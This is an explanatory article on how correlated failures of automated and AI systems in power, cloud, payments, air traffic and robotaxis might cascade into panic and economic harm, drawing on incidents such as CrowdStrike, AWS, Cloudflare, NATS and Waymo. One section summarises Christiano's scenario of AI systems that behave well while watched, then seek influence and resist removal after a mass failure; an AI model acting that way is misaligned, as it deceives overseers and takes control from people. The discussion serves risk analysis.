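# Could failures of automated systems cause panic and a loss of confidence in essential services?

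## The claim and its origins

Critical infrastructure means services whose loss quickly harms safety or the economy, such as electricity, communications, payments, transport, water and food supply. Automated systems, which act without a person deciding each step, do much of the work in these services. Engineers, economists and AI safety researchers have asked what would happen if many such systems failed at about the same time. Some answer that the failures would spread, people would stop trusting the services, and their reaction would worsen the damage until the economy suffered.

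Suppose the software that schedules a region's power stations, the network that carries its card payments and the system that routes its food deliveries all stop within a few hours of each other. Do residents wait while engineers make repairs, or do they empty the cash machines and supermarket shelves? If they empty them, does the region lose a few days' business or slide into a recession?

### The four links

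The pessimistic answer has four steps, starting with a correlated failure, in which several systems fail close together more often than chance would produce. This requires the systems to have something in common, or something outside to strike them all at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one shared fault, supplier, update or input brings the systems down directly. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows devices, without one computer having to bring down the next. The disruption took ten days to resolve, according to The Irish Times' *The internet broke again and we all shrugged* (2025).

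A shared cause can make simultaneous failures much more likely. If two control systems each fail on one day in a thousand, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days, or once in some 2,700 years. If a tenth of each system's failures instead come from an update that both receive, both fail on the same day about once in ten thousand days, or once every 27 years. Each system still fails on one day in a thousand, so an operator who watched only one of them would notice no difference. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the general rule that expected losses add up in the same way whether or not failures depend on each other, while the chance of several severe losses at once can change a great deal.

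The next stage is a cascade, a failure that spreads because the loss of one system overloads or disables others that depend on it. Winter Storm Uri set off a deadly cascade in Texas in February 2021. *Resilience to High Consequence Cascading Failures of Critical Infrastructure Networks* describes how the storm cut natural gas production, gas-fired power stations then failed, and the failures spread to the wider power grid, the water supply and the petrochemical industry. A cascade needs a dependency that transmits the harm, and it needs the usual barriers to be out of action: spare capacity, a second supplier, or a manual fallback, which lets people keep a service going without its automation. Barriers often share a weakness with the system they protect, as when a hospital's diesel generator depends on fuel deliveries that have also stopped.

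The next step in the chain is a loss of confidence, which happens when people's expectation that a service will work falls enough to change what they do. People have to notice the failure, expect it to last or happen again, and have some way to respond, such as withdrawing cash or stocking up on food. Their response must also harm the service. The clearest example is a run, a surge of withdrawals or purchases that people make because they expect others to withdraw or buy first. "Panic" here means a run or a sudden withdrawal from a service, not the older sense of irrational flight, and a person who joins a run may be reasoning well. A failure need not lead to any of this. The Irish Times column remarked on how calmly the public takes big internet outages, and attributed the calm to habit because such outages happen about once a year.

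The economic downturn comes last, when output falls across the economy and stays down after the services return. Most outages cannot cause one, because customers make their delayed purchases a few days later. The disruption would have to last, bankrupt firms that have little cash, or make lenders and investors hold back.

The chain slightly oversimplifies the claim. A long blackout can damage an economy without any loss of confidence, so the fourth link does not always need the third. The third can also worsen the second, as when a rush on petrol stations leaves repair crews without fuel. But the full claim requires all four links, and each one lowers the odds. If the first link had an even chance of holding, and each later link had an even chance once the one before it had held, all four would hold one time in sixteen.

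### Ordinary automation and AI

Neither CrowdStrike's update nor the Texas blackout was a failure of AI, and most automated systems in essential services are not AI-driven. A protective relay, for instance, disconnects a power line when the current exceeds a limit. An engineer sets that limit and can test the relay above and below it. An AI-driven system makes decisions using a model trained on data, and no one writes its rules that way.

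*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, illustrates the second kind with an invented electricity company. The company's software, trained on years of market records, predicts prices minute by minute and starts and stops power stations according to expected profit. An engineer at the grid operator accidentally puts simulated data showing a huge oversupply of power into a public feed. Within seconds the software shuts down several large plants, and the region loses power.

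Arnold and Toner describe two differences from cases like this. Engineers can validate many older systems by exhaustive testing or mathematical analysis, but a learned model has far too many possible states for that. Learned models are also especially likely to malfunction under distributional shift, when conditions differ, even subtly, from those in their training data. The blackout story is weaker support for this contrast than it seems, because a ten-line program with the rule "stop the plant when the price falls below cost" would have accepted the same false data and stopped the same plants. With the learned model, however, nobody could have listed beforehand all the inputs that would mislead it.

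People easily confuse failures of AI with failures of other automation. Arnold and Toner use the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, to show how competitive pressure leads to accidents, but add that the aircraft does not use machine learning. People may also blame AI or automation for a failure that neither caused. Engineers need to know the true cause to make repairs, but it may matter less to public confidence because people act on what they believe. A false rumour that AI has brought down the banks could start a run just as a true report could.

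### From infrastructure studies to Christiano

The second link is the oldest part of the idea. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, argued that infrastructures depend on one another both physically and through information and communications technology, citing the 1998 failure of the Galaxy 4 telecommunications satellite. Lewis and Petit, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, likewise describe how one malfunction can spread between infrastructures and escalate a crisis. Panic has also been imagined without AI as the cause. In Local News Matters' *fight for control threatens to destabilize and fragment the internet* (2021), the director of a Berkeley project on long-term risks to the internet imagined a morning when the internet has broken down, no credit card works and no news site loads,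 and people start panic-buying and empty the cash machines.

Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a world that has handed so much of its work to machine learning that it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure". A local shock, perhaps a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, leads a few automated systems to respond badly. Their errors make the disturbance worse, which pushes other systems further from the conditions in which they learned to act. Those systems then fail too, making it worse again. Christiano expects people to add to the trouble, both out of fear and because the incentives that normally keep institutions working have broken down.

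In Christiano's story, distributional shift causes a cascade, as each failing system helps to create unfamiliar conditions for the others. The process can therefore sustain itself, whereas in Arnold and Toner's story an engineer supplies the strange data once, by mistake. Christiano's cascade requires that the systems act on a shared environment, such as a market or a power grid, and that few of them stop or hand over to a person when conditions become unfamiliar. Christiano does not test either requirement against a real network.

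The essay's ending also depends on Christiano's view that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems have good reason to perform well while people are watching. Once society can no longer recover from a mass failure, the systems gain more from holding power after the catastrophe than from continuing to behave well. Some of the failures in this version are therefore deliberate, and the lasting harm is that people are left with capable, influence-seeking systems they probably cannot remove. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano again described people handing their work to a collective of machines more powerful than themselves and finding, over time, that they could not reverse the changes.

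The infrastructure version of the claim doesn't require hostile or scheming AI, only systems that fail together and people who react badly. Readers have confused this version with Christiano's from early on. A commenter under Christiano's essay complained that a Vox summary made it sound like a societal breakdown followed by machines that are good at persuading people, whereas the commenter read it as ending with AI systems in control of military force. Without the influence-seekers, Christiano's account still explains how failures might spread among learned systems, but not why people would be unable to switch them off and repair the damage. Christiano was cautious even about the full version, and wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely.

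### Economists and emergency planners

Economists described a similar chain in finance. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2020), the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system, set out four stages by which a cyber incident could grow into a crisis: context, shock, amplification and systemic event. The third link appears on its own at the tipping point. According to Finadium's summary, *ESRB publishes report on systemic cyberattacks*, this comes when important institutions stop lending because they are no longer willing to, although their systems would still allow it.

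Five years later, the ESRB's *AI and systemic risk* (2025) applied this worry to AI. In a monoculture, where many institutions rely on the same software, model, data source or provider, a single flaw or corrupt update could make them all fail together. The report also cites a finding from psychology that people are slow to trust an algorithm, but once they see it make a mistake, they abandon it faster than they would a human adviser. A visible error could therefore set off a rush to exit positions taken on the algorithm's advice. VoxEU's *AI financial crises*, however, allows that AI may either raise systemic risk or help to stabilise the system. Danielsson's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of lecture slides on the financial system, cautions that an analysis of systemic risk has to show which existing weakness a trigger would act on, not just list triggers. This caution also applies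 outside finance.

In December 2025, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, asked readers of TIME to imagine waking to a flickering internet, failed card payments, ambulances sent to the wrong address and emergency broadcasts they no longer trust. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Truby grants that governments and companies already have procedures for patching servers and restoring networks. But he argues that they have no plan for preventing "social panic and a breakdown in trust", or for keeping diplomacy and basic communication going in a fast-moving crisis. The first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage, and investigators might learn only later, or never, that AI had played a part. Truby therefore wants emergency plans to apply even when officials suspect, but have not confirmed, that AI is involved.

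The editor of the finance blog Naked Capitalism called Truby's emphasis bizarre in a preface to a reprint of Cecchetti and Lumsdaine (2025), *AI and Systemic Risk*, a column drawn from the ESRB's report. The editor wrote that the real risk is the breakdown of key systems that no one can readily repair. The objection has some force, since CrowdStrike's customers had technical procedures and recovery still took ten days. But it is also a little unfair, because Truby's plan includes switching critical infrastructure to manual control. The essay's bigger weakness is that Truby assumes the public will panic. Truby mentions smaller outages and surges of disinformation that have already happened, but names none in which a panicking public did more harm than the fault.

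### Two inferences to avoid

Sienicki and Sienicki, two researchers in Poland, published their failure-mode analysis in October 2026. They break the routes by which AI might lead to catastrophe into steps and ask for separate evidence for each. Their work is conceptual. They don't score failures or estimate probabilities, so they can't show how likely the chain is, but they identify two bad inferences that people make about it.

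One mistake is to infer a cascade from correlated failures. Several services may fail together because they share a weakness, or because the failure of one disables the next, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that "correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade". An investigator who sees ten services go down within an hour cannot tell from the timing alone which has happened. A Spectator article on what an AI version of Chernobyl might be makes this mistake. It imagines a case in which trading systems that learned from the same data misread the same headline and sell at the same moment, and calls this a cascade. This is a common-cause failure, and a cascade would begin only when the falling prices forced other traders to sell. Using a variety of models helps prevent the common-cause failure, while stopping the cascade calls for a way to interrupt the selling.

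The other bad inference is that a collapse of infrastructure would end humanity. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three outcomes that writers on catastrophe tend to treat as one: extinction, a permanent loss of the capacity for civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Widespread failure of essential services does not establish any of them. People live in many places and under different conditions, they can adapt, and a failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Anyone who claims that the outcome is permanent needs to explain what would stop people from repairing the damage. In Christiano's account, AI systems that hold on to power would stop them. The infrastructure version has no such explanation, so it supports at most the claim of a severe disaster from which people could still recover.

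## How far automated systems run essential services today

Automated systems already make most of the second-by-second decisions in electricity, communications and payments, usually by following rules that engineers wrote. Machine-learning models are common too, but in the electricity industry they mostly forecast, check and recommend. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have begun to take on more of this work. The damage a faulty system could do depends more on what it can do before a person steps in than on whether it contains AI.

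### Three levels of authority

An automated system can advise a person, act within limits while a person can override it, or act alone faster than a person can follow. Suppose a model underestimates tomorrow evening's electricity demand by 20%. An engineer who reads the forecast may notice that it is too low for a cold day and ignore it. If the forecast goes straight to software that schedules power stations, the software will schedule too few, but staff will have hours to notice and start more. If a model that could disconnect a city in a tenth of a second made a similar error, the city would lose power before staff could react.

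In an account of a 2026 conference panel, Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that Vikas Singhvi of the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, divides a grid operator's work into making sense of information, deciding, and acting. A model may be excellent at interpreting alarms but have no power to open a switch. An operator's right to override the model can also mean little in practice, since someone who must approve 500 recommendations an hour has about seven seconds for each.

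The EU's AI Act similarly treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, according to the Florence School of Regulation's *The AI Act in the electricity sector*. That would probably include a model that decides when to cut off the power supply, but it would not include a power company's customer-service chatbot.

The table sorts common uses by level. An asterisk marks those that usually rely on a learned model.

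| Sector | Advises a person | Acts, but a person can override it | Acts alone, too fast to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Demand and renewable forecasts*; control-room assistants* | Dispatch software that sets power stations' output | Protective relays; automatic disconnection of customers when supply falls short |
| Communications and cloud | Fault alerts; code suggestions* | Staged configuration changes; coding agents with permission to make changes* | Rerouting around broken links; replacement of failed servers |
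| Transport | Air traffic flow planning; collision warnings to pilots | Driverless metro trains under a control centre | Automatic train braking; robotaxi driving* |
| Food | Demand forecasts* | Automatic orders*; warehouse robots | Safety stops on warehouse machinery |
| Payments | Alerts to fraud investigators* | Holds on unusual transfers | Card approval rules; fraud scoring* |

Most of the systems that act alone are still ordinary software, for practical reasons. A relay has to respond within a few hundredths of a second, and engineers already have a good rule from physics, because too much current damages the line. A learned model would add little, and engineers could not test it fully. Operators also have to answer for any blackout. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations*, a market-research summary, describes fast growth of AI in forecasting and planning but limited use in real-time autonomous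 control, because of security, regulatory and operational risks.

Learned models act alone where nobody can write a good rule. No engineer can list every way a pedestrian might look to a camera, or every pattern of card fraud. Individual mistakes also have limited effects. A wrongly declined card inconveniences one shopper, and a robotaxi that brakes for a shadow holds up one street. The effects are no longer limited if the same fault hits every car or card at once.

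### Electricity

Forecasting is the most established use of AI on the grid. Enlit World reports that, of the uses in one review, only forecasts of demand and renewable output had reached the top of the nine-step scale engineers use to rate a technology's readiness.

As of August 2025, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages 90% of the state's electricity load, uses two forecasting tools based on machine learning, according to its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large users that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead, and update every hour. They average the results of several kinds of model, and a separate neural network provides an extra forecast for some extreme weather. Both tools advise staff, who use the forecasts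 to identify and analyse problems in the market.

A different program decides how much each power station in Texas should produce. It uses conventional optimisation to find the cheapest mix of generation that keeps the lines within their limits, and sends new instructions about every five minutes. Operators can overrule it. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies in its market came from wrong data entering this program. The rule-based checks meant to catch them were slow and prone to error, and some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. This resembles Arnold and Toner's invented blackout, in which false market data caused a learned model to make mistakes, but the Texas program is conventional software. ERCOT was developing a machine-learning tool to find such errors sooner, so AI might reduce a risk here that older automation created.

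ERCOT listed advising operators in an emergency only as a possible future use of language models. It named obstacles including incomplete data, staff with little training in machine learning, and security standards that restrict cloud computing. It also warned that language models lack safety guardrails and are not adapted to physical principles.

By the summer of 2026, California had gone further. The California Independent System Operator coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Every day it receives more than 500 new requests to take generating equipment out of service and 200 more for transmission equipment. Staff must check that granting them together will not leave the grid short of power or overload a line. Khuhro reports that a group of AI agents now does a first review. One agent writes a nightly analysis and flags anomalies, another answers questions about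 procedures with citations, and a third monitors critical outages and alerts staff when conditions change. The system reviews 500 requests in under eight minutes, or about one second each. Human review takes around 40 hours of staff time for each day's requests, or about three and a half minutes each.

Some of these agents are labeled "autonomous", but human reviewers make the final decisions, so the system is advisory when judged by who holds authority. Khuhro, an executive at OATI, which built the system, gives results for its speed but not for how often the agents miss a dangerous combination of outages. When an audience member asked how to test for such misses, the panel recommended comparing the AI with older methods and keeping people in the loop. Human review is a weaker safeguard if reviewers look closely only at the requests the agents flag, because they would then approve problems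 the agents missed, despite having full formal authority to stop them.

Surveys show that AI is widespread in electricity companies but rarely cover what it is allowed to do. Curro, Andreadou and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, collected data from distribution system operators, the companies that run local power lines. According to ATA Insights' *How the EU AI Act is quietly reshaping electricity grids*, an announcement for a webinar with members of that team, over 60% use AI in core grid operations. Its examples of AI on European grids are demand forecasting, predictive maintenance and dealing with customers, none of which requires AI to be able to switch anything off. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many operators would lose control of their lines if a model failed.

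A 2026 S&P Global survey found that the utilities and oil and gas firms it covered had invested in autonomous, agentic AI faster than other industries had. The US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). According to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), uneven results and decisions that nobody can audit have held back wider use.

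In September 2026 New York regulators began auditing utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) mentions its use in inspections, outage modelling and customer service. A utility can come to depend on tools like these without giving them any control. For example, if the outage model fails during a storm, the lines still carry power but repair crews may go to the wrong places.

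### Communications, transport, food and payments

Automated systems in communications networks were acting on their own long before the current wave of AI. When a cable breaks, routers exchange messages about which paths still work and redirect the traffic, often within seconds. Cloud providers run software that continually checks servers, stops sending work to any that fail to respond, and starts replacements. Engineers choose the rules, but they cannot approve each repair. Configuration changes usually go out in stages, so an engineer can stop a bad one if its effects show up before the last stage.

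Coding agents are harder to classify. An agent that drafts a change for an engineer to read only advises, but one that can release the change through an automatic pipeline acts under human supervision. An agent might also write the rule by which a network reroutes traffic. That rule would then run on its own at full speed without a learned model, so the network would still count as ordinary automation, even though any mistake in the rule would have come from AI. Counting the learned models in a live network therefore understates how much AI has shaped it.

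In air traffic, planning software compares expected flights with airport and airspace capacity, and human managers decide which flights to delay. Controllers then keep aircraft apart by giving instructions to pilots. Most airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system that tells the pilot to climb or descend. Its instructions are formally advice, but international rules generally require pilots to follow them even when a controller has told them the opposite, so in practice the system has nearly complete authority for a few seconds.

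Railways give simple rules more control. Automatic protection applies the brakes if a train exceeds its permitted speed or passes its stopping point. Driverless metros add automatic driving, supervised by a control centre that can stop the trains. Robotaxis are the clearest case in transport of learned models acting alone. Remote staff can suggest a way round an obstacle or withdraw the fleet, but they cannot brake for a child who runs into the road. Cities rely far more on buses, trains and lorries, so losing a robotaxi fleet would do most harm if the stopped cars blocked other traffic.

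Food supply runs more slowly, so there is more time to correct automated errors. A supermarket's forecasting model estimates sales of each product from past purchases, the weather and the calendar. Ordering software then subtracts the stock in hand and sends an order to the warehouse. Staff can change the order, though a large shop sells too many products for anyone to check them all. An error usually takes a day or more to empty a shelf, which leaves time to send another delivery. Failures are harder to absorb in warehouses, where workers may be unable to find food that is already in the building if the software that tracks the location of each pallet stops.

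Payments are where a learned model comes closest to having everyday power over an essential service. When a customer presents a card, the bank has a few seconds to approve or refuse the purchase. Rules check the balance and the card's status, while a fraud model scores how unusual the purchase looks. If the score is high enough, the purchase can be refused without any human decision. Banks have used neural networks for this since the 1990s. That long record is evidence that AI with this much authority won't necessarily cause a collapse soon, although refused customers have usually had another card or some cash. Those alternatives would not help if a fault made many banks' models refuse ordinary purchases on the same day.

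### Gartner's forecast

The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicted that "misconfigured AI" would shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. Its analyst Wam Voster suggested the cause might be a well-meaning engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point. In Gartner's example, a predictive model misclassifies normal demand as instability and cuts off power across regions or whole countries.

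Gartner published the forecast in a press release without giving a probability or explaining how it reached its conclusion. CybersecAsia made this criticism and added that security vendors can easily amplify such predictions. It argued that poor management of the surrounding systems, such as automated accounts with too many permissions, is a bigger danger than the AI. The criticism is reasonable, but one of the two experts quoted, Darren Guccione, has a commercial interest because he heads Keeper Security, which sells software for managing such accounts.

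The forecast is less extreme than it sounds because it covers so many countries. The G20 includes 19 countries, as well as the European Union and the African Union. If each country had an independent 1.8% chance of such a shutdown every year, the chance of at least one shutdown in two years would be about 50%. That rate is equivalent to about one shutdown per country every 55 years. If "by 2028" includes all of that year, the required yearly chance falls to about 1.2%. But these rates count only shutdowns caused by misconfigured AI, and national shutdowns from any cause are rare in most G20 countries.

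The power-grid example is also weak. Gartner states that modern power networks rely on AI for real-time balancing, but in Texas a conventional program does the balancing, and Verdantix describes autonomous control as limited across the industry. The devices that disconnect customers in an emergency normally respond to a measured fall in the grid's frequency, so a bad forecast wouldn't trigger them directly. The example could happen only if an operator let a learned model cut off supply on a national scale, the error got through testing, and no independent limit stopped it. Rob Demain, the other expert quoted by CybersecAsia, warns that AI recommendations could come to override established manual checks, which would be a step in this direction.

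An agent with wide permissions seems a more likely route. It could copy a wrong setting into ordinary control software at many sites, and that software would then act on the setting at full speed. The agent would need only an account that lets it change configurations, not authority to balance the grid. This would fit both Gartner's warning and the critics' complaint about permissions. An agent that disabled a cloud service and stopped card payments might do great harm, but it would not fulfill Gartner's forecast, which covers only systems that interact with the physical world.

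Gartner wants every such system to have an override that only authorised operators can use. This would help if a model made bad decisions over several minutes, but it could not stop a disconnection that takes a fraction of a second. Using the override could also cause a shutdown. In 2021, the operators of the Colonial Pipeline in the United States shut it down after a ransomware attack on the company's office systems, while they assessed whether the attack could spread to the pipeline's controls. If operators did the same because an AI system was behaving strangely, people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI had caused the shutdown.

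Investigators may also lack the records to tell whether an AI system caused an outage. An expert quoted by Wilden said that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done, or why. After a national outage in 2027, some people could therefore say that Gartner's prediction had come true and others could blame an ordinary software fault, with no evidence to show who was right.

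## Why many automated systems can fail at once

A small error, such as a misplaced decimal point, could cut off a whole country's power only if it reached many systems or if many systems reacted badly to it at once. Operators guard against this by keeping systems separate and giving the important ones a backup. These precautions work well when failures are independent, but separate systems often share software, suppliers or data, and sometimes nobody notices what they share until they fail together.

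### The arithmetic of a shared cause

If ten electricity companies each have a 1% chance of losing their control system in any given week, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten lose it in the same week is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. At that rate, it would be unlikely to happen even once in a period as long as the age of the universe.

Now suppose that a tenth of each company's failures come from a software update that all ten receive. The chance that all ten fail together is then about 0.1% each week, or about once in 19 years. Average reliability has not changed, but a simultaneous failure of all ten has become 10¹⁷ times more likely.

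Reliability engineers call the shared fraction of failures, here a tenth, the beta factor. It limits how much extra backups can help. An eleventh company would make a total failure another hundred times less likely if failures were independent, but if it installed the same update as the others, the chance would stay at about 0.1%.

Past records can hide the risk of shared failures. If failures are independent, at least one company fails in 9.6% of weeks. That figure falls to 8.7% if a tenth of failures are shared, because some failures then happen in the same week, and the industry looks slightly more reliable. With this level of shared failures, a regulator who studied ten years of records would have a 59% chance of finding no week in which all ten companies failed. The beta factor is hard to estimate in practice because each company sees mainly its own failures.

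Systems can fail together in at least four ways. The table gives one well-documented incident for each, except dependence on a provider, which has two.

| What links the systems | Incident | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| One update goes to all of them | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | None |
| They depend on one provider | Amazon's cloud, October 2025 | None reported |
| They depend on one provider | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Indirect: the faulty file fed a machine-learning filter |
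| They run the same software and meet the same unfamiliar input | UK air traffic control, August 2023 | None |
| They copy or react to one another | Waymo robotaxis, December 2025 | Direct: learned models drive the cars |

### One update, sent everywhere

CrowdStrike's security software loads early when a Windows computer starts, to catch malicious programs that also start early. It compares activity on the computer with files of suspicious patterns. The company sends out new files frequently because attackers keep changing their methods.

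In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of pattern with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch did no harm for five months because every pattern accepted any value in the last field, so the software never read it. On 19 July the company sent out a pattern that required a particular value in that field. The software tried to read a 21st value, reached memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

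The company's tests missed the flaw in its software because all twelve automated test cases accepted anything in the 21st field. The program that checked new files also missed it because it assumed that 21 values would arrive. Several earlier files had gone out successfully, but none of them used that field, so they gave no evidence about it.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes how the affected computers repeatedly crashed and restarted. Such a machine is hard to repair remotely because it may crash again before it receives a correction. By 29 July about 99% of the Windows machines running the software were back online. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. An organisation with a mix of operating systems would therefore have lost only some of its computers.

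CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these files in stages. The faulty file belonged to a part of the software that works from patterns written by the company's engineers and is separate from its machine-learning models. The outage is easy to blame on AI by mistake because CrowdStrike markets the product as AI-powered.

### One provider, many customers

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other organisations. Its customers and many of its own services use a database called DynamoDB. Late on 19 October 2025, other computers lost contact with DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region because the database's entry in DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses, was empty.

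AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the blank entry to two copies of an updating program interfering with each other. A separate program regularly plans which machines should receive traffic, and three copies of the updating program, in separate locations for resilience, apply those plans. Each copy checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the one in force.

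That night one copy ran unusually slowly. Before it finished, another copy installed a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its own outdated one, which the other copy deleted along with every address in it. The deletion also left the system in a state that none of the copies could repair. AWS ran several copies so that one failure would not stop the updates, but all of them could write to the same record.

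Engineers identified the source within 50 minutes and restored the addresses in a little over two and a half hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. While the database was unreachable, the system that manages Amazon's physical servers lost its registrations for many of them. It then tried to re-register so many that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some machines. Later that morning, automated health checks failed on servers that had not yet received their network settings, and the health-check system took working equipment out of service until engineers turned off the automatic removals.

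The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise's *AWS Outage*. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach them, and rented servers already running stayed up. AWS turned off the address-updating programs worldwide while it worked on a fix. AWS does not mention AI in its account of the outage.

A month later, on 18 November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare came closer to involving AI. Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, began to return error pages. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes lists X, OpenAI and Anthropic among the services affected.

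Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits, or features, it uses to calculate the score. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions had filled this file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software allowed at most 200. The new file exceeded that limit and crashed the software that directs traffic.

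The company generated a new file every five minutes and sent it across its whole network. At first only part of the database had received the change, so good and bad files alternated, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down too. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, once engineers had distributed an older file by hand, and every service was back after about six. Some customers used an older version of the software, which did not crash but gave every visitor a score of zero, so sites that blocked bots turned away real people.

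An oversized file could have crashed a program without AI in the same way, since the model's output played no part in the failure. But AI helps explain why the fault spread so fast. Bots change their tactics quickly, so Cloudflare updates the model's inputs everywhere within minutes, which leaves little time to notice a bad file. CrowdStrike sent out its patterns quickly for a similar reason, and organisations hurrying to patch flaws found by AI face the same pressure.

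### A backup with the same flaw

NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, had a backup for the program that prepares flight plans for controllers. The backup had its own power supply and data feed and was in a different room. On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the main program and the backup both shut down within about 20 seconds of receiving one flight plan.

CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for the UK aviation regulator, traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The program searched for the point where the aircraft would leave British airspace. It rejected two candidates because they did not appear in the airline's original plan, then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. DVL did appear in the original plan, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.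 The program therefore placed the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry, and shut itself down to avoid sending false data to controllers. The backup received the same plan, ran the same code and shut down too.

Staff could enter only about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the program handled as many as 800 at busy times. NATS reported that automatic processing stopped at 08:32 and was fully restored at 14:32, and that the last flight restrictions ended at 18:03. The backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week. The regulator estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

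The repair took six hours partly because the flight plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the program down again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours. By its own estimate, the manufacturer then found the solution within 30 minutes.

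The program had handled over 15 million flight plans in almost five years without causing a delay. NATS had specified how it should deal with duplicate names, but the manufacturer left that part out of the code. The backup was mainly meant to take over if a computer broke, but it ran the same software and so had the same mistake. The program contained no AI, but two copies of a learned model would also share their flaws, and engineers would have more trouble finding those flaws because they couldn't trace them to a missing line of code.

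Shutting down was a reasonable precaution against impossible data, and NATS recorded no safety incidents that day, but it caused trouble because every copy of the system shut down at once.

### Robotaxis in a blackout

Robotaxis are also generally programmed to stop when they cannot decide what to do. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting in already crowded streets.

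Each request made the others wait longer. Suppose ten workers can together answer 20 requests a minute. If 19 requests arrive each minute, the queue stays short, but if 25 arrive, it grows by five every minute. After half an hour 150 cars are waiting, and the last will stand still for seven and a half minutes. The stopped cars also block traffic, which can cause more cars to stop. A small rise in demand can therefore stop much of a fleet, even if every car and every worker performs as usual.

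In a filing to its California regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and some stops had ordinary causes such as heavy traffic. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. Waymo suspended the service about 55 minutes later and resumed it in most areas the next day.

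*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes a worse situation. City agencies identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. One emergency worker spent 53 minutes on the company's hotline for first responders, mostly on hold, so that queue was overloaded too. The agencies thought this was an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filing reports, but acknowledged that they could not easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

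Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The shortage of remote help supports this view. But the cars all needed help at once because they ran the same software, whereas human drivers at a dark junction do not wait for permission from one office. Waymo has since given its cars more information about blackouts so that they request help less often. This should shorten the queue, but more cars will also act on the same model's output without a person checking it. If that output is wrong in an unusual blackout, cars across the fleet could make the same mistake.

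Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, and its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 4 July 2026, some of them ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco, Popa reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). When heavy rain flooded the area that November, the company acted sooner, reducing its fleet before it paused the service. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and the flooding disabled another, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

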